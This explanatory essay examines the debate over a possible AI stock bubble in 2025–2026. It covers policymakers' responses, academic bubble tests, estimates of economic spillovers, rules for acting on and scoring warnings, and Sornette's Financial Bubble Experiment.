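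In the survey of fund managers, more of them feared a bubble in October 2025 than in August, yet they held less cash. This counts against a better version of Wood's argument, that worried investors have already sold and left fewer people to sell in a panic.

Both work for firms that invest other people's money. ARK is known for funds that invest in fast-growing technology companies, so Wood has an obvious reason to reassure its customers. Lamont manages portfolios at Acadian Asset Management, and his interest is less clear. When he wrote his reply in early 2026, he thought AI shares were not yet in a bubble but that one might be forming.

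### How policymakers responded

According to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026), the minutes of the Fed's October 2026 meeting, released in November, mentioned risks to financial stability from AI, and some officials raised the possibility of a half-point interest rate increase in December. This is much closer to a signal than Powell's remark, which came just after a rate cut.

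However, the minutes do not show that the Fed would raise rates because of AI shares. Energy prices had pushed up inflation, and central banks around the world were tightening policy in response, as the ECB explains in its review. The Fed was in a similar position in March 1997, when it raised rates to curb inflation soon after Greenspan questioned share prices.

Vujčić's proposals in November aimed to limit the damage from a crash rather than to influence prices. He wanted funds to match the notice investors must give before withdrawing money to the time it takes to sell their assets. If a fund promises to repay customers within a day but its bonds take three weeks to sell, it must accept a poor price when many customers leave at once. He also wanted larger reserves at money market funds, which hold short-term loans and offer customers something close to cash, and he suggested considering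 limits on hedge fund borrowing.

These are proposals, and the ECB cannot impose them on its own because European law sets most of the rules for funds. The ECB was firmest on banks, where it supported keeping the existing requirements for extra capital and the existing limits on borrowers, with room to adjust them later, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). European regulators had their strongest powers over banks in 2026, but the money most exposed to AI shares was in investment funds, insurers and pension funds. The Federal Reserve Board had a similar difficulty in 1929 with lenders outside the banking system.

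## What academic experts can contribute to the debate on AI investment

Academics cannot back a warning with policy, so they have to rely on evidence. The quality of that evidence depends on what they are claiming. Talk of an AI bubble mixes together five claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | What academics can measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Performance on tests and in trials | How long progress will continue |
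| How much firms will pay for it | Use, spending and productivity | Whether suppliers or customers keep the gains |
| Whether prices exceed value | Whether prices outran profits and investment | Profits decades from now |
| When prices will fall | How often similar booms ended in a crash | The date |
| Who else would be hurt | Effects on spending, trade and borrowing | Hidden debts and panics |

### What AI can do and what firms will pay for it

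Some of the talk of an AI bubble in 2025 assumed that AI models had almost stopped improving, and the Bank of England listed disappointing progress among the events that could bring prices down. But models kept improving quickly, and by September 2026 investors were worried that two leading developers wanted the industry to slow down.

Economists have misjudged technology before. Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet's growth would soon slow drastically and that its economic impact would be no greater than the fax machine's. Krugman was wrong about the internet, but internet shares crashed two years later. Readers who avoided the shares on his advice would have escaped the crash, though for a mistaken reason. Even an investor who correctly foresaw what the internet would become could have lost a fortune by buying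 in March 2000.

Economists have better evidence on what firms will pay for, though they disagree about how to interpret it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it little or not at all. They thought AI's effect on productivity was small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity probably had older causes. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, believes a small gain has begun, but in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports the more optimistic view that the gains had already taken off after productivity growth doubled in 2025.

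Even large gains need not reach shareholders. If several suppliers offer similar models, competition pushes the price down towards cost and customers keep most of the benefit. Investors can also pay for the right equipment too early. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give the example of the fibre-optic cables that telecom companies laid around 2000, which eventually proved useful although the financing and timing were often wrong. They also set out how much revenue AI equipment must bring in each year to pay for itself:

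revenue needed = cost of equipment / useful life + running costs + required return × capital invested

A data centre that costs $10 billion, lasts five years and has running costs of $1 billion a year needs $4 billion of annual revenue to give investors a 10 percent return: $2 billion to recover the initial cost, $1 billion for running costs and $1 billion for the return. If better chips make it obsolete after three years, it needs $5.3 billion a year. An engineer who knows how quickly chips become obsolete may therefore contribute more to the debate on overinvestment than an economist who studies share prices.

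The five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match, and use the investment figures to estimate how large a productivity boom the companies must expect. Economists can then compare that estimate with productivity figures as they come in.

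### Whether prices exceed value

Several statistical tests for bubbles look for explosive growth, meaning that a price rises by a larger percentage the higher it already is. In a simplified form, the researcher estimates

change in log price = α + β × previous log price + noise

and treats a β reliably above zero as a sign of a bubble. Central banks use a version of this test to monitor markets.

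Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, showed that a new technology can cause the usual bubble test to give a false positive. While firms adopt the technology, expected profits grow unusually fast, and so does fundamental value. In simulated markets with such a technology and no speculation, the test reported a bubble in 93 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the price measure, instead of the expected 5 percent.

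To address this, they estimated how the Nasdaq index moved with investment in information technology, patents and productivity from 2006 to 2019, then tested only the part of the price that these measures did not explain. They found no explosive growth in that part between 2020 and 2025. On average, the index was about 17 percent below the level these measures implied. When they applied the same method to the 1990s, they found unexplained explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000, though this result was weak and depended on the years used for the estimate.

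The correction has a serious flaw when used to judge AI shares. Chen and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent rise in technology investment justifies a 23 percent rise in the Nasdaq (1.1^2.141 ≈ 1.23). If overexcited investors pay for too many data centres, the wasted spending raises the estimate of what shares are worth and hides the bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their result limits how much explosive growth remains but does not rule out speculation. The usual test, without the correction, did not find explosive growth in the Nasdaq in those years either.

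An index can also hide bubbles in individual companies. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, tested the shares of 12 large technology and chip companies with a method that allows for changing volatility. They found bubbles still under way in early 2026 in Alphabet, the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker Micron, but no sustained bubble in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon. Like Chen and colleagues, they found none in the Nasdaq as a whole. Six of the 12 stocks crossed their threshold for explosive growth after 2022. Only about one in ten should cross it by chance, so luck is an unlikely explanation, although it is harder to rule out because the shares tend to rise together.

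Sarkar and Wells use "bubble" to mean a period of accelerating price growth, which is very different from overpricing. They date the collapse of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but the price reached about $147 two months later and was far higher in 2026. An investor who read "collapse" as a reason to sell would have missed large gains.

Wang and Chen also divide the industry into segments, from chips and data centres to AI developers and the companies that build applications. They see the greatest danger in private AI developers, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits, and think the revenues of the leading infrastructure companies justify much of their value. This is nearly the reverse of Sarkar and Wells's list, in which chip companies are prominent. The two can be reconciled, because private companies have no daily share price to test, and a chip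 company's share price can accelerate because its profits are accelerating. Wang and Chen offer a framework and interpret other people's evidence, but have not yet run the tests they propose.

### Who else would be hurt

Economists have models of how a fall in share prices affects the rest of the economy, so they can say more about how much damage a crash would do than about when it will happen. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model to estimate how much the boom had added to American output by the third quarter of 2026. He estimated that building data centres had added only 0.3 percent, mainly because he assumes that the country imports three-quarters of what goes into them, and that the rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6 percent. If both reversed, he estimated, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second,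 which he describes as "nothing resembling a recession".

Much of the risk to the economy is that shareholders would spend less if share prices fell. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents more a year for each additional dollar of share wealth. A $3 trillion fall in share values would then reduce spending by $81 billion, about a quarter of 1 percent of yearly output. If the whole $75 trillion stock market fell by 30 percent, spending would drop by about $600 billion, or nearly 2 percent of output, before any interest rate cuts reduced the effect. Furman's reassurance therefore applies to a loss of the gains from AI and may not apply to a crash as large as the one after the technology boom. Chinn also expects slower growth rather than a contraction, but adds that disorder in financial markets could make things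 worse and concludes, "So who knows."

Furman notes in *What If?* that the model handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. It is therefore weakest on the danger that worries central banks most. In Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centres could need investment worth 3.6 percent of output every year until 2032, with a growing share financed by forms of debt that mask the real risk.

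Capital Economics expects an AI pullback to hurt Taiwan and Korea, which supply the equipment, more than the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Some Americans might benefit from a smaller boom. Former Fed vice chair Lael Brainard (2025) argued in a December presentation that AI's demand for capital raises financing costs and crowds out other investment, which she calls unbalanced growth. Furman's figures are consistent with her argument, since American spending on new commercial buildings and factories, apart from data centres and power, fell 13 percent in a year.

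### Who should act on a warning

Whether a warning is worth acting on depends on who hears it. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L if prices crashed. If the probability of a crash is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Taking the precaution pays when

p > C/L

If a precaution costs 1 and saves 8 in a crash, a supervisor should take it whenever the probability of a crash exceeds 12.5 percent. By the same rule, the investor riding a bubble in the earlier example should sell only if that probability exceeds 40 percent.

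Suppose a professor puts the chance of a crash in the next year at 20 percent. The supervisor should act and the trader can reasonably ignore the warning, even if both believe it completely. If the professor gives ten such warnings and is right about the odds, two crashes will follow on average, and the supervisor will have spent 10 on precautions and saved 16. So acting on all ten warnings is the right policy, even though eight of them will look like false alarms.

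The rule is only as reliable as the estimates of cost and loss. If a precaution would prevent only half the damage, the supervisor's threshold rises to 25 percent. The people who pay for a precaution may also differ from those who benefit. When a regulator makes funds hold more cash, the funds' investors give up some return every year, while companies that depend on calm markets get much of the protection.

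Academics can help with every part of this calculation. Furman's simulation estimates L, and if he is right that the damage would be modest, costly precautions are justified only at a higher probability. Professors can also send their analysis to the authority that could act on it, as the European Systemic Risk Board does with its warnings about housing. Newspaper articles mostly reach savers, who have the least use for an undated warning of a 20 percent risk.

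### How to score a warning

The ECB economists' warning of August 2026 included no date or size, so nobody can check it. To be checkable, a warning needs an event, a deadline and a probability. For example, a professor could give a 30 percent chance that, before 1 December 2028, the Nasdaq will close at least 40 percent below its level of 1 December 2026.

A common way to score such a forecast is the squared error, also called the Brier score:

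score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. The 30 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the market does not crash and 0.49 if it does.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent expects an average score of 0.21 for saying so (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). Saying 60 percent to get more attention raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse. The 40 American industry run-ups, 21 of which ended in a crash, show how different forecasting habits would have scored.

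| Forecast of a crash within two years | Average score over 40 run-ups |
|---|---|
| Always 100 percent | 0.475 |
| Always 0 percent | 0.525 |
| Always 53 percent, the historical average | 0.249 |
| 80 percent before the 21 crashes, 20 percent otherwise | 0.040 |

An expert who always predicts a crash scores hardly better than one who never does. Someone who always quotes the historical crash rate scores better than both, so experts add something only if they can tell dangerous run-ups from harmless ones. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because even an excellent forecaster sometimes scores badly. Judging skill takes dozens of forecasts, and most professors make only a few in a career.

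### Attempts to predict the date

Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, looked for early signs of bubbles by mapping who cited whom in research on the web from 1994 to 2001 and on AI from 2017 to 2024. Web researchers split into smaller groups and collaborated somewhat less during those years, while AI researchers' groups grew and their collaboration rose strongly.

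Chelikavada and Bennett also trained a model on the volatility of American shares and on new stock market listings in the 1990s, then applied it to the years of the AI boom. The model labelled 2023 as the year a bubble burst, but no AI bubble burst that year. They conclude that the AI boom is either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble. A forecast based on a single past bubble cannot separate what is typical of bubbles from what was peculiar to that one.

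#### The Financial Bubble Experiment

Didier Sornette, a physicist who became a finance professor at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, made a more ambitious attempt. He and his colleagues believe that buyers who imitate one another leave a recognizable pattern in prices, which they describe with this equation:

log price = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

Here t is time and T is the most likely date for the bubble to end. The first part of the equation makes the price rise faster and faster as T approaches, and the cosine adds swings that come closer together. The team fitted the equation to thousands of price series every week and used the best fits to estimate a range of dates for T.

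To test the method fairly, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, wrote down their forecasts and kept them secret for about six months. Until then they published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so that readers could later confirm the forecasts had not been edited. They promised to reveal every forecast, including the failures. A historian using these documents would therefore see the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones, which people are more likely to remember.

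The team said the delay was meant to avoid problems of "liability, ethics and speculation". Secrecy also kept the forecasts from moving the prices they were about, though the researchers had not seemed worried about that effect. MIT Technology Review (2009) reported their argument that even investors who knew when a bubble would end could rationally stay invested, since the returns were large and a crash was not certain.

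The first round covered four assets. For each, the team gave a window with a 90 percent probability of containing the end of the bubble.

| Asset | 90 percent window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 19 October to 17 December 2009 | Growth stopped within the window; an 11 percent fall came about two weeks after it |
| European company bonds | 11 October 2009 to 9 February 2010 | Growth had slowed one or two months before the forecast |
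| Gold | 13 October 2009 to 7 September 2010 | A 13 percent fall began within the window |
| Cotton | 5 December 2009 to 9 April 2010 | A 12 percent fall began within the window, then prices rebounded strongly |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazilian shares and gold as successes. ETH Zurich's summary, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), said that cotton could be seen as a partial success or a failure. If cotton counts as a success, the four forecasts score 0.21 on average, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. If it counts as a failure, they score 0.41, which is much worse. If the event had been defined as a fall of at least 10 percent that began within the window, cotton would have counted and Brazilian shares would not. The team admitted that it would have liked to define success precisely in advance.

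The third round was much larger. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, identified 27 bubbles and gave date windows for 25 of them. They later marked their own results on a scale they called "somewhat subjective", and gave at least 15 of the 25 date forecasts the top mark. But 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last prices the team had used, so many of the successes probably came from one shared fall. This makes the 25 forecasts much weaker evidence than 25 independent ones.

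### Should academics warn at all?

The first argument against expert warnings is the risk of false alarms. The public may judge a warning as a trader would, by whether prices fall, so a professor who correctly puts the chance of a crash at 20 percent will usually look wrong. Dean Baker lost credibility this way over American house prices, and in Asako and Ueda's model, warnings that may come too early have little power to end a bubble. Mistaken warnings could also lead governments to act when they should not. Chen and colleagues worry that officials who mistake a useful technology for a bubble could slow its adoption and the growth it would bring.

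Professors may also gain from predicting a crash, since they can own shares, advise funds or sell books, and a frightening forecast attracts more attention than a dull one. In Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles*, the economist Silvio Borner said that anyone who could really predict bubbles should give up being a professor and become the richest man in the world. This is a fair challenge to someone who claims to know when a bubble will burst. It applies less to a professor who sees a 20 percent chance of a crash, because that estimate may be valuable to a financial supervisor even if it is useless for trading.

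Sornette argued that people had regarded the financial crisis as unpredictable and that "consequently no one was blamed". A dated public warning makes it harder for officials and bankers to say afterwards that nobody could have known. It also makes academics accountable for their forecasts, such as Sornette's wrong one for American shares in 2003 and 2004.

Warnings also give people time to prepare, even if they don't affect prices. According to Sornette's account in The National, he told hedge fund managers in 2007 that Chinese shares faced a major correction. They replied that the government would never allow one before the Beijing Olympics, and the market began to collapse three weeks later. A bank supervisor who was not fully convinced by the same warning could still have asked how much the banks had lent against shares.

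If academics say nothing, the debate is left to people who often have more to gain or lose from what they say. Cathie Wood sells technology funds, and some IMF economists thought before 2008 that strong dissent could ruin their careers. A tenured professor has less to fear from an employer, but should still publish any shareholdings and outside income alongside a forecast. This applies even to a sealed forecast, because the forecaster could trade on it before anyone else had read it. A sealed forecast also gives nobody time to prepare. To give a useful warning about AI shares, a professor would have to publish the event, date and probability openly, accept that the announcement might affect the outcome, and say so just as publicly if the danger later seemed smaller.
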